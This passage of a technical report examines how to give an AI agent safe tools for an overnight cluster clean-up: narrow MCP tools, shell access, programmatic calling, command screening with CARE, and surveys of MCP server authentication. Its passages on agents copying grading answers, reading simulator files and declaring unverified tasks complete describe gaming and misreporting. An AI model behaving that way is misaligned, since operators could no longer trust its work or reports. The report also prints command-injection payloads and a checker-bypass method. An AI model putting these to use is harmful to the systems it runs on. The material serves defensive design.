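The team needs to put the limit in both the tool's description and its code, and keep the two consistent. Without a check in the code, nothing stops the model from exceeding the limit. Including the limit in the description lets the agent know about it before a call is refused, and lets an administrator review it without reading the source. If an engineer raises the limit in the code from five to ten but forgets to update the description, the agent may still stop after five each night. Generating both the description's wording and the check from one configuration value avoids this.

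### What makes a tool narrow?

A tool is narrow if its developer can list in advance every change that an accepted call could make, and would tolerate the worst of them. The only change `remove_idle_node` can make is to remove an idle, unreserved node from the batch pool, up to five times a night.

Three properties of the tool keep that list short. The tool performs one operation. Its arguments specify a target or a value and never contain instructions for another program to interpret. Its credential permits little beyond that operation, which matters because a fault in the function could cause any action the credential allows. If the cluster server's account can also cancel jobs, the list is longer than the tool's description suggests.

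Typed arguments do not make a tool narrow. The `execute_sql` example in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has a complete schema that requires two strings, `region` and `query`, and describes each. The schema accepts both `SELECT name FROM nodes` and `DELETE FROM nodes WHERE true` as queries, since both are strings. An MCP proposal on HTTP headers used the example to show how the region could be sent in a header, not to recommend a tool design.

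Google's MCP server for Spanner, its cloud database, has a real tool of the same name, `execute_sql`. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool can query and change data, but a caller needs a separate `commit` tool to make the changes final and `update_database_schema` to change the database's structure. This limits `execute_sql` somewhat, although it can still empty a table.

A narrow equivalent fixes the statement in advance and lets the model supply only a value:

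```sql
SELECT running_jobs, reserved, version FROM nodes WHERE name = @node
```

With the *spanner-sql* tool, the developer writes the SQL statement, and the database treats each parameter as a value, which cannot replace a table or column name. If the model supplies `node-17' OR 'a'='a`, the database searches for a node with that entire string as its name and finds none.

### When a narrow tool passes its argument to a shell

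A tool can look narrow from the outside and still let its caller run arbitrary commands. Suppose that a hurried developer had written the removal with `kubectl`:

```python
subprocess.run(f"kubectl delete node {node}", shell=True)    # unsafe
subprocess.run(["kubectl", "delete", "node", node])          # better
```

If `node` can be any string, the first line is open to command injection. The value `node-17; kubectl delete nodes --all` makes it run two commands, the second of which deletes every node. The other version starts `kubectl` without a shell, so the semicolon has no special meaning, but the value `--all` would still reach `kubectl` as an option and delete every node. The pattern in the input schema blocks both values if the server applies it.

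This kind of fault is common. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. Twenty-seven (51%) were command injections. Another 16 were similar faults, in which untrusted input reached a file path, a network request, a database query or a code interpreter. An ordinary tool call triggered 40 of the 53.

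The `webpage-to-markdown` tool, from a server called Markdownify, has a narrower purpose than most. It takes a single web address and converts the page to plain formatted text. The server checked only that the address was not empty, so a caller could make it fetch pages from the server's internal network. The maintainer then restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses and blocked private ones. A user replied that the new check had the same loopholes as the project it came from.

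#### Do better descriptions help?

The same researchers examined the definitions of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers. Most descriptions explained the tool's function in about a sentence. Only 130 (7.00%) included security guidance, such as a warning about misuse or a limit on access. Parameter descriptions included such guidance in 34 cases (1.83%). Only 234 tools declared an output schema, so the other 87% had no schema requiring results to include a time or a source.

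The researchers then tested whether better descriptions would stop attacks. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which arguments are dangerous. It rewrites the description to name the risk and the kinds of request to refuse. It can also add a reflection step, in which the model reconsiders a planned call before the client sends it. The test used 792 malicious prompts aimed at 130 tools with known vulnerabilities, and GPT-4o as the agent's model. The share of attack attempts that succeeded was as follows:

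| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| With a generic warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| With a warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| With a warning about the identified risk | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The drop from 57% to 7% is large, given that no code changed. But a warning about the wrong vulnerability worked nearly as well as a correct one and much better than a generic one, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious. The reported measures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls the warnings blocked, and a model that refused every call would have scored a perfect 0%. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might resist more of the attacks without a warning.

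The attacks came from the user's own prompts, so they are weaker evidence about instructions hidden in data the agent reads, which are the more likely attack on an unattended clean-up.

Good tool descriptions are worth writing, especially for servers whose code the team cannot change. But they don't fix the vulnerable code, whereas a pattern check can reject `--all` every time.

### Read-only modes and selectable tools

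Some official servers let a team restrict what an agent can do without writing new tools. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* describes headers for its MCP server that select groups of tools, individual tools or a read-only mode. A local copy of the server takes the same settings as command-line flags or environment variables. Users can combine the settings, as in an example that enables all the pull request tools, plus one tool for writing issues and one for reading files (GitHub, 2025).

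Read-only mode overrides the other settings. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), citing GitHub's documentation, reports that the mode disables write tools even when the user has explicitly enabled them. This is sensible because a mistake in the list of tools then can't restore write access.

The client still sets the header, so an agent that can edit its own configuration file or call GitHub through a shell could get around it. A token without write permission gives firmer protection because GitHub checks the token whichever route the request takes. GitHub (2026) added automatic filtering of the tool list, so the list can match the token's permissions.

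Google's Spanner server offers a second tool, `execute_sql_readonly`, which accepts any query but runs it in a read-only transaction, so the database rejects changes. This is better than checking the query text for dangerous words, because in some databases even a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. However, the tool's schema still lists a `readWriteTransaction` field, and the advice to leave the transaction setting alone appears only in the description. Omitting the field would make the limit clearer.

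Such a tool limits what the agent can change, but the agent can still read every table its credentials cover, including those unrelated to nodes. Google Cloud's *Use the Spanner remote MCP server* lists separate permissions for reading and writing databases, and mentions custom roles. A team could use a role without the write permission as a second barrier against changes, but would have to restrict reading separately.

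Source metadata is also easily lost with the Spanner tool. Spanner can report the exact time to which a read-only result refers, in a field called `readTimestamp`, but Google Cloud notes that the database does not return it by default, and the tool's input schema has no option to request it. A model could add the database's current time as an extra column, but it would have to do so in every query.

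### What narrow tools cost

A team that writes its own narrow tools has to maintain each one. If the scheduler introduces a new state for nodes that are shutting down, the team has to update the schema, the description, the function and their tests. The servers in the SpellSmith study averaged almost 19 tools each. The team also has to fix security vulnerabilities. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that a typical security fix changed about 204 lines in three files and came 37 days after the first report. Four of the 41 repaired vulnerabilities remained exploitable.

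Definitions also take up space in the model's context, the limited amount of text that it can consider at once. In the same study, a basic description averaged 15 tokens, the units in which models read text, while one with security guidance averaged 264. A hundred tools with the longer descriptions would use about 26,000 tokens before the agent did anything, compared with about 1,500 with the basic ones. MCP recommends that servers list tools in a fixed order, which helps model providers reuse earlier processing of the same text. This can make the definitions cheaper, but they still take up the same amount of space.

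Merging tools saves tokens. When GitHub consolidated its tools for managing projects, it cut their token use by about 23,000, or 50%. But a merged tool tends to be less narrow. If the team replaced its two tools with a single `manage_node` tool whose `action` argument could be `read` or `remove`, neither the tool's name nor its annotations would distinguish a status check from a removal. Merging tools that only read data avoids this problem.

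Narrow tools can't perform operations that nobody foresaw, and this is the drawback that is hardest to plan for. Suppose a job on node-17 finishes but the scheduler still counts it as running, so `remove_idle_node` rejects the request every night. An engineer with a shell would find the dead process and clear the record. The agent has no tool for this and can only report the problem. In an overnight clean-up, that costs a few hours' rent for one machine, and the team can decide in the morning whether to write another tool. Tools this narrow would be a poor choice for an agent whose job is to diagnose unfamiliar faults.

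A general tool poses the least safety risk when it can only read data. Willison built an MCP server for Datasette, a program for publishing and exploring databases, with three tools. They list the databases, show the structure of one, and run any SQL query, though for now queries can only read data. A similar set would let the clean-up agent investigate a stuck node in ways the team had not anticipated, while removals still went through the narrow tool.

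### Can the metadata itself be wrong?

An output schema can require `observed_at` but cannot ensure that the time is correct. The most likely mistake is that a developer fills the field with the time the function ran, so a monitoring sample from 14:00:00 is stamped 14:00:40. The value passes schema validation, and the model receives a precise but false timestamp, which may be worse than none. The tool should instead copy the time from the system that made the observation. The `source` field needs the same care. If a developer hardcodes it as `scheduler`, it will still contain that value when the tool falls back on monitoring data.

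Clocks can also disagree. If the monitoring machine's clock is 40 seconds fast, a 40-second-old sample looks new. A host can reject times in the future, but it can't detect a clock that makes data look only slightly newer than it is.

Deliberate forgery calls for cryptography. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, propose a format for documents that agents read, such as company policies, which binds each document's metadata to its content. Suppose that the database team keeps its list of reserved nodes in such a document. Version 3 reserves node-04, and version 4 moves the reservation to node-17. For version *n*, the system computes

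*h_n* = SHA-256(*h_(n−1)* : *c_n* : *n* : *editor_n* : *time_n*),

where *c_n* is a hash of the content and *h_(n−1)* is the result for the previous version. If someone later changes the date on version 3 to make it look like the newest, the recomputed value no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Each published change also produces a checkpoint, which records the current version and hash of every document. An auditor can use it to reconstruct what the agent could have read on a given night.

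The chain has no secret key, so anyone can compute its hashes. *ContextNest* includes in its threat model an attacker who can write to the stored histories, and promises to detect the change, but it concedes in its limitations section that someone with write access can modify the content and the hashes together. A forger who recalculated every later hash, including the checkpoints, would leave a chain that looks valid. The team could catch this by keeping a recent checkpoint hash somewhere the forger cannot write.

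The chain also does not establish that a document is correct. In the stricter of its two modes, ContextNest requires someone other than the author to approve each version, but a reviewer can approve a false statement, which the hash will then protect.

The evidence so far is thin. Sulpovar and colleagues had scheduled their test of tamper detection but not yet run it. In another test, a model answered 30 questions from retrieved documents. It got 97% right when ContextNest selected the documents, 93% with a keyword search that included outdated versions, and 90% with a keyword search of current versions only. The scores differ by one or two questions. Excluding outdated versions from the search did not raise the score, so they cannot explain most of ContextNest's lead. Sulpovar's company, PromptOwl, develops ContextNest.

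Live data, such as a node's status, is outside the chain by default. ContextNest stores instructions for fetching it and a hash of the result, but not the result itself. An optional staging area keeps the full result for 30 days by default and chains its hash to earlier ones. With this area enabled, the team could establish after an incident which reading the agent had received. They still could not establish that node-17 was idle at 14:00:40, because the hash can be used to check whether the reading was altered, but not whether it was accurate.

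The removal tool limits the damage from false metadata more directly. If an attacker makes `get_node_status` report every node as idle and every reading as new, the agent will request removals that it should not, but `remove_idle_node` checks the scheduler's record itself and refuses to remove any node that is busy. This protection fails if the attacker controls the MCP server that runs both tools, because that server holds the credential for deleting nodes. The scheduler would then have to enforce the rules about pools, reservations and running jobs itself.

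## Do agents perform better with a general command tool?

Narrow tools let the operations team list every change its agent could make, but they also limit the agent to the work they cover. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, compared two groups of agents on the same tasks from two benchmarks. One group had typed tools, which are separate functions that each have a schema for their arguments. The other had only bash, a common shell that runs any command or script. The agents with bash scored higher on both benchmarks and used fewer tokens.

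The benchmarks consist of office work, so their results are good evidence about such work. They are much weaker evidence for giving a shell to an agent that removes nodes, because the scores do not show whether an agent did anything harmful or unauthorised during a task.

### Five interfaces on the same tasks

The study compares five ways to equip an agent:

- **Typed tools.** The agent calls functions from a fixed catalogue, one at a time.
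- **Bash.** The agent has only the shell.
- **Bash and typed tools.** The agent has both.
- **Bash and saved scripts.** The agent has the shell and a directory in which it can keep scripts for later tasks.
- **Programmatic tool calling.** The agent writes programs whose only actions are calls to the typed tools.

Each interface ran with two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the same task text and stopping rules.

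TheAgentCompany, the first benchmark, simulates a software company. Its 174 tasks include screening job applications on a file server against requirements posted in a chat channel. The agent works with four services and 17 colleagues, all played by another model. Programs then check how many of a task's checkpoints the agent reached. The 480 tasks of APEX-Agents come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and a language model grades the results. Mean scores and model costs per task were as follows:

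| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9%, $1.20 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 39.8%, $0.52 |
| Bash | 69.4%, $0.37 | 67.1%, $0.56 | 48.5%, $0.48 | 44.6%, $0.40 |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2%, $0.55 | 66.3%, $0.60 | 47.2%, $0.60 | 45.5%, $0.42 |
| Bash and saved scripts | 67.1%, $0.35 | 66.4%, $0.61 | 46.9%, $0.50 | 45.9%, $0.44 |
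| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9%, $0.64 | 45.1%, $0.54 | 40.1%, $0.61 | 37.8%, $0.48 |

Across both models, agents scored 24.6 percentage points higher with bash than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0). On APEX-Agents, the difference was 6.2 points (3.6 to 8.7). The share of TheAgentCompany tasks that agents solved completely rose from about 25% with typed tools to 49% with bash. Agents also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens with bash, depending on the model and benchmark.

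APEX-Agents gave 960 comparisons between bash and typed tools, one for each pairing of task and model. Bash scored higher in 220, lower in 144 and the same in 596. The choice of interface mattered most in software engineering and least in corporate law.

### Why a shell helps

With typed tools, the model makes a call, reads the whole result and then writes the next call. Anthropic points out that each such call takes a separate run of the model, and that intermediate results pile up in the context whether they are useful or not. In a shell, the model can pass the output of one command straight to another. To find the idle nodes in the cluster, it could write:

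```bash
kubectl get nodes -o custom-columns=N:.metadata.name --no-headers \
  | sort > all.txt
kubectl get pods -A -l job-name --field-selector=status.phase=Running \
  -o custom-columns=N:.spec.nodeName --no-headers | sort -u > busy.txt
comm -23 all.txt busy.txt
```

These commands save a list of all nodes and a list of nodes that are running jobs, then print the names that appear only in the first list. The model receives a few names instead of fifty status reports. But it receives no source metadata, such as versions or times of observation, because the commands were not written to include it.

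According to Mak and colleagues, agents combined commands or used similar features of the shell's language in 94% of shell calls on TheAgentCompany and 97% on APEX-Agents. On APEX-Agents, 68% of calls contained a loop or a condition, and the median call was 12 lines long. The median number of calls on TheAgentCompany fell only from 14.0 with typed tools to 12.8 with bash, but the tokens in those calls and their results fell by more than half, so smaller results account for more of the saving than fewer calls do. Agents repeated 16.2% of their calls exactly with typed tools, compared with 0.3% with bash.

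Giving agents typed tools as well as bash changed the mean score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents. Both intervals include zero, so the study detected no gain. This is probably because a shell can send the same requests to the same services as the typed tools. Agents that could save scripts largely rebuilt the catalogue of typed tools. A script for the file server that did the same job as existing typed tools appeared in 122 of the 348 runs on TheAgentCompany. Adding the typed tools still raised the cost, and Opus 4.8 used more than twice as many tokens per task on TheAgentCompany as it did with bash alone.

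Adding `remove_idle_node` to an agent with an unrestricted shell and a powerful credential would not protect node-17, because the agent could still use `kubectl`.

### Programmatic tool calling

Programmatic tool calling lets a model combine calls without a shell. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes the feature for the Claude models. In the clean-up, it would work as follows:

1. The team marks `get_node_status` as callable from code.
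2. The model writes a Python program that uses the tool as a function.
3. Anthropic runs the program in a sandboxed container.
4. Whenever the program calls the tool, it pauses, and the team's application receives a tool call labelled with the program that made it.
5. The application checks and runs the call and returns the result to the program, which continues.
6. When the program ends, the model receives only the program's output.

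The program might be:

```python
idle = []
for i in range(1, 51):
    r = json.loads(await get_node_status({"node": f"node-{i}"}))
    if r["running_jobs"] == 0 and not r["reserved"]:
        idle.append([r["node"], r["version"], r["observed_at"]])
print(idle)
```

Unlike the shell commands above, this program keeps the version, which `remove_idle_node` requires, and the time of observation.

Authorisation works as it does for direct calls, because every call in step 5 reaches the application with a tool name and arguments, and the application can apply the same rules and quotas. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* tells developers to check permissions on each call, including calls from programs. In OpenAI's system, programs are written in JavaScript and cannot access the network directly or start other programs. But if a developer lets a program call a shell, the program is no more restricted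 than that shell.

Writes are a worse fit than reads. OpenAI advises direct calls by default for writes and anything that needs approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". In Anthropic's version, a call that gets no answer within about four minutes times out, and the model typically tries again. If an engineer takes five minutes to approve the removal of node-17, the application may receive two requests to remove it. The version check in `remove_idle_node` makes the repeat harmless, but many tools lack such a check.

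#### Mixed results

In the comparison by Mak and colleagues, programmatic calling used fewer tokens than direct calls in every case, but it scored below bash throughout. It raised the score only for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, from 44.9% to 52.9%. About 35% of the programs on that benchmark reported a failure, compared with 7% of direct calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that models struggle to coordinate several calls in one program and to handle errors partway through.

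Anthropic reports a similar split in its own tests. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service and needs only one or two calls per turn, scores also stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8%. Starting a container and writing a program adds overhead that outweighs the savings when a task needs few calls.

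Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found better results for programs on simpler tasks. The researchers, from the consultancy PwC, gave 14 models 309 function-calling problems, and 11 of the models did at least as well with programs as with direct calls. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% with direct calls and 82.8% with programs. Three older OpenAI models lost between 20 and 27 points with programs because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python could not read. Programs were also better for very long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out direct calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, but it completed all 100 in a program, which would matter for a large cluster.

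The functions in this test were stubs that returned their own arguments and contacted no service. When a problem needed the result of one call as input to the next, the model had to supply that value from its own knowledge, which is possible for the area of a circle but not for the number of jobs on node-17. The test therefore shows only that recent models can write correct calls in code. The 35% failure rate on TheAgentCompany is a better guide to how well their programs handle real results.

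A program is useful for inspecting the fifty nodes in the clean-up, because the model has no decisions to make between readings. Removing a node takes one call, so a program would save almost nothing.

### Does the advantage carry over to infrastructure?

Part of the 24.6-point gap may be due to the particular typed tools used. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools of its own, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, with 54 for the four services and six for files. They cover operations relevant to the tasks but not everything a shell can do. Agents limited to these tools failed mainly by leaving work incomplete or running into problems with the environment or access, as would be expected if some useful operations were missing. On APEX-Agents, where the tools came with the benchmark, bash led by only 6.2 points. The tasks also differ between the benchmarks, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap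 a better set of typed tools would close.

This issue hardly arises for the clean-up, where two tools cover the whole job.

A larger problem is that the scores measure only finished work. An agent that deleted an unrelated file along the way could still earn full marks unless a checkpoint covered that file. The scores also don't show whether an agent acted on out-of-date data. In the clean-up, an agent that removed twenty nodes and killed one job would score well if judged by the number of nodes removed.

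While the study's benchmark was in development, some agents with a shell took unauthorised shortcuts. Some found the grading scripts in a public code repository and copied the answers instead of doing the work. Others read the files that controlled the simulated colleagues instead of contacting those colleagues. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. They could fix these problems afterwards because the shortcuts had harmed nobody and every task could be run again. An agent that found a similar shortcut on a live cluster, such as a forgotten administrator credential, might do damage before anyone knew the shortcut existed.

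When agents with a shell failed on TheAgentCompany, they most often ended the run by declaring the task complete without verifying it. A clean-up agent that did this could report removing a node that was still running, and the team would keep paying for it.

Mak and colleagues recommend bash only "when arbitrary execution can be isolated", and they recommend programmatic calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue. They caution that their advice may not hold for later models, some of which both companies have already released.

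### What can isolation mean on a live system?

An agent that works on documents is easy to isolate. The software copies the files into a sandbox, the agent works on the copies, and someone checks the result before it replaces the originals. The shell in APEX-Agents is close to this, as it restricts which files a command can reach, removes environment variables that might contain secrets, and limits execution.

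The clean-up cannot be isolated in the same way, because its sandbox must let commands reach the Kubernetes API and use a credential there. A command that deletes every node uses the same connection and credential as one that deletes only node-17, so the sandbox does not stop it.

A sandbox still protects everything else. A planted instruction could not make the agent read the engineer's private files or send data to an unknown address if the sandbox blocked both. The remaining risk is what the agent can do to the cluster, which the team has to limit by other means.

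One option is to rehearse the commands on a test cluster, which would expose a script that selects every node instead of only the idle ones. It would not protect the job on node-17, because the test cluster does not run the same jobs at the same times.

Restricting the credential is more effective. With only the `node-reader` role, the shell could not delete a node however the model phrased the command, so the team would need to review a short list of permissions rather than every possible command. This does not help when the agent needs to remove nodes, because a Kubernetes role cannot allow deletion only for idle nodes.

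The team can also keep the credential outside the sandbox and have separate software attach it to each request. Code in the sandbox then cannot copy or leak the credential, although it can still misuse the access while it runs.

### Why is a command harder to authorise than a named operation?

A policy engine can compare the arguments of `remove_idle_node` with its rules, but for a shell command it has to predict what a program will do. Each of these lines could remove node-17:

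```bash
kubectl delete node node-17
kubectl delete node "$(head -n 1 idle.txt)"
./nightly-cleanup.sh
```

The target is explicit only in `kubectl delete node node-17`. The line with `idle.txt` reads the name from a file when it runs, so a checker would also have to read the file, which could change between the check and the deletion. The script could contain anything, and the agent may have written it a minute earlier.

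Computability theory shows that no checker can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would delete a node. A checker can refuse every command it cannot fully analyse, but that would exclude many of the combined commands and loops that made bash efficient.

Restricting an agent to a list of read-only commands is also harder than it sounds. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A check let read-only commands through, but an attacker could disguise a harmful command by changing its spacing and abbreviating its options, because the checker and the shell interpreted the same text differently.

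Asking a person for approval leaves them with the same difficulty. An engineer can understand "remove_idle_node, node-17, version 41" at a glance, but she has to read a 12-line program with a loop carefully. She also has to approve the whole program before anyone knows which nodes the loop will select.

### Screening commands before they run

CARE, from Liu and colleagues, is a program that inspects each shell command just before it runs. It works in three stages. The first rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and simple disguises without running anything. The second gives it four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the type of command, the files it reads or writes, its resemblance to 139 known patterns of attack, and suspicious structure such as heavy nesting. CARE combines them as

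risk = 0.3 × *type* + 0.3 × *files* + 0.3 × *pattern* + 0.1 × *structure*.

With the default settings, CARE allows a command with a risk below 0.15 and blocks one at 0.35 or above. For commands in between, the third stage blocks those with one especially strong sign of danger and sends the rest to a language model. In one test, a command set a script to run when the shell closed. It scored 0.60 for its type and zero for everything else, giving a total risk of 0.18, so CARE sent it to the model, which blocked it.

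Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. It caught 76% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the safe ones, taking about two milliseconds on average. A language model that judged every command caught 67% and wrongly blocked 11%. Another model, built to detect unsafe content, caught 82% but blocked nearly half of the safe commands. CARE was therefore the most practical of the three, and it barely reduced the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed.

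In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. With its 76% detection rate, CARE would stop 76 of these and miss 24. It would also block about 90 safe commands, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes, and engineers could learn to override them.

Results were worse on 600 commands that a model wrote when prompted to carry out attacks. Without a guard, 75% of the commands ran successfully in a test container. CARE reduced this to 53%, or to 37% when it blocked every uncertain command instead of consulting a model. The model that wrote the attacks was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made it too lenient.

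CARE assesses one command at a time, without access to the user's request. It can therefore miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps, and it cannot check whether node-17 is idle. The tests used attacks on Linux machines, so CARE's success rate on harmful cluster commands is unknown. Liu and colleagues present it as an addition to sandboxing and other protections. For the clean-up, it would be a useful last check on a shell that already has a restricted credential.

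### One tool for a whole API

Some infrastructure providers have adopted general tools that are less open than a shell. Cloudflare, which runs networks and cloud services for websites, offers its entire API through an MCP server with two main tools. `search` finds operations in the API's description, and `execute` runs JavaScript that the model writes to call them. A program for `execute` might look like this:

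```javascript
async () => {
  const r = await cloudflare.request({
    method: "GET",
    path: `/zones/${zoneId}/rulesets`
  });
  return r.result.map(s => s.name);
}
```

It requests the sets of security rules for one website and returns only their names.

Carey's *Code Mode* gives Cloudflare's reasons for this design. The company began with separate servers for its products, each with a fixed set of tools, but could not update them by hand fast enough to keep up with an API of over 2,500 operations. With `search` and `execute`, the agent can use a new product without anyone writing a new tool, and the two definitions take up only about 1,000 tokens. Carey rejected a shell because many environments do not provide one and because it would expose far more to attackers than Cloudflare's sandbox, which has no file system and blocks outside connections by default.

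The token saving is large, though the headline comparison overstates it. One tool per operation would need about 1.17 million tokens with full schemas, or 244,000 if each schema includes only the required arguments, according to Cloudflare's documentation. Even the lower figure is too high for practical use, but it applies only to an agent that needs the whole API, not to a clean-up that uses two tools.

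AWS makes a similar case for the tool that can call any AWS operation. It argues that a small set of tools leaves more of the model's context free, and that the tool can support new operations within days of their launch.

As with `run_command`, a gateway cannot authorise a call to `execute` based on the tool's name, so authorisation has to happen elsewhere. When an engineer connects an agent to Cloudflare's server, she chooses which permissions to grant, and the server limits the agent's token to them. The program receives a function for making requests, and software outside the sandbox adds the token, so the program never has access to it. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers who copy the design that "Code execution does not replace authorization", and tells them to enforce permissions and approvals in that outside software before any change takes effect.

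This makes the tool easier to control than a shell. Each request leaves the sandbox with a method, such as `GET` or `DELETE`, and a path that identifies the target, however complicated the program is. If the operations team built a similar server for its scheduler, the software outside the sandbox could allow every read and refuse any deletion that lacked a version, without analysing the program. The team would still have to decide which of the API's operations to permit, and a rule that allowed every `GET` would expose any secrets that the API can return.

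## What do surveys of deployed systems and production failures show?

Many public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and applications lack the controls that would protect node-17. In a survey of nearly 8,000 running servers, two in five let callers reach their tools without authentication. A survey of open-source applications found that most run tools without anyone's approval. Engineers and companies have also described production failures in which an agent deleted live systems. Usually the agent had a credential that could delete far more than its task required, which is a simpler cause than the one that killed the job on node-17.

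### How many servers authenticate their callers?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. These servers controlled access as follows:

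| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could read over 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses.

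A study published in September 2026 gives a much more reassuring figure. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses from two public registries and reached 76 servers, of which 63 (83%) required authentication. The result depends heavily on the registry:

| Registry | Tried | Reached | Required authentication | Open | Connection failed later |
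|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | 29 | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Smithery | 150 | 56 | 53 | 0 | 3 |

Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers behind a shared OAuth login, supplied most of the sample, so the 83% mainly reflects its default setting. In the official registry, 35% of the 20 servers that Sohail reached were open. This is close to the 40.55% from the larger study, but 20 servers are too few for a firm comparison. The two studies also found their servers differently. A registry lists servers that someone chose to publish, while a search engine can also find servers exposed by mistake.

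The contrast between the registries suggests that a host's default can matter more than how careful each developer is. Sohail cautions that developers who choose such a host may also be more careful. The paper dates its measurements to June 2025, which may be a mistake, because the specification revision it relies on has the same date.

Neither study could reach servers on private networks, where a team would normally put a tool that removes nodes. Such a server might have better protection than the public ones, or none because its developers trusted the network.

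### How well do servers follow the OAuth rules?

Zhou and colleagues also tested how OAuth worked in practice. Of the 2,428 servers that used it, 1,118 advertised Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a new client register itself. The researchers excluded duplicates, servers that failed during testing, 316 that they couldn't access because of enterprise controls, and some others, which left 119. They connected to these from Visual Studio Code through software that recorded the login and could alter it.

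Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 in total. The two most common groups were:

- **Registration flaws (96.6% of servers).** The authorisation server let an anonymous client register an attacker's return address, or accepted a client ID that nobody had registered.
- **Flaws in protecting clients on users' own machines (85.7%).** The authorisation server accepted a login without PKCE or with a weak form of it, or the approval page did not show where the code would go.

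The sample contains only servers with Dynamic Client Registration, so these figures do not describe all OAuth servers. The 316 servers behind enterprise controls may also be better protected than the 119 that remained. Open registration normally lets an unknown client choose its own return address, so much of the 96.6% reflects a weakness of the method rather than mistakes by individual developers. This supports MCP's decision in July to deprecate that method. The missing PKCE checks are harder to excuse, since the specification has relied on PKCE since March 2025.

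Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* presents letsauth, a newer dataset that records which of 23 requirements from the July 2026 revision each of 39 public servers meets. The servers include those of Asana, Atlassian and Zoom. The requirements include advertising PKCE, supporting Client ID Metadata Documents, and giving the address of the server's metadata when refusing a request.

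By 3 November 2026, letsauth had observations for 611 (68%) of the 897 combinations of server and requirement. Because an observation can also record that a feature is missing, this percentage does not show how often servers comply or which requirements they most often meet or miss. Brennenstuhl calls the project an early preview with partial data.

The scanner behind letsauth reads only public metadata, so it can detect that a server advertises PKCE but not whether the server would reject a login without it. Zhou and colleagues tested this by altering the login. The dataset is still a useful first check for a team about to connect its agent to one of the 39 servers, because every entry includes a date and the method used.

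#### Where the 8.5% figure comes from

The often-repeated figure that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by Astrix Security, which sells software for managing the credentials of agents and other programs. Astrix downloaded the README files from 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to classify the credentials that each file mentioned. The model classified about 53% of servers under static keys and tokens, 8.5% under OAuth and 26.4% under "unknown".

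About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, so the sample was about 3,700 servers rather than 5,200. A README can also be out of date or leave out a login method that the code supports.

Also, Astrix looked at the credentials a server uses to reach the service behind it, such as a token for GitHub, whereas its figure is usually cited to show how servers authenticate their callers. In the clean-up, the relevant credential would be the one the cluster server uses for the scheduler, which MCP's authorisation rules do not cover. The 30.45% from Zhou and colleagues is a better estimate of how many servers use OAuth to authenticate their callers, at least among remote servers on the public internet.

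Later articles report the figure even less accurately. Dumbris (2026), in *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth*, says the sample included "enterprise deployments", although Astrix studied only public repositories. Lumar's *MCP authorization* dates the finding to March 2026, five months after Astrix published it, and places it beside the rules for how a client finds an authorisation server.

#### Faults in the server's code

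A server can authenticate every caller correctly and still run a harmful request. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) reports 68 vulnerabilities in MCP servers on the public internet, found by sending requests and observing the responses. They include a database injection and a server that would send requests to a cloud platform's internal credential service. MCP was designed for local use, and the study attributes the vulnerabilities to adding HTTP without matching security defaults.

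*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) describes an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues, which looked for vulnerabilities and maintenance problems in 1,899 open-source servers. The earlier study used static analysis, which examines code without running it. This method can find a dangerous shell call, but it can't establish whether an operator requires a login to reach the server.

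### How many applications ask before running a tool?

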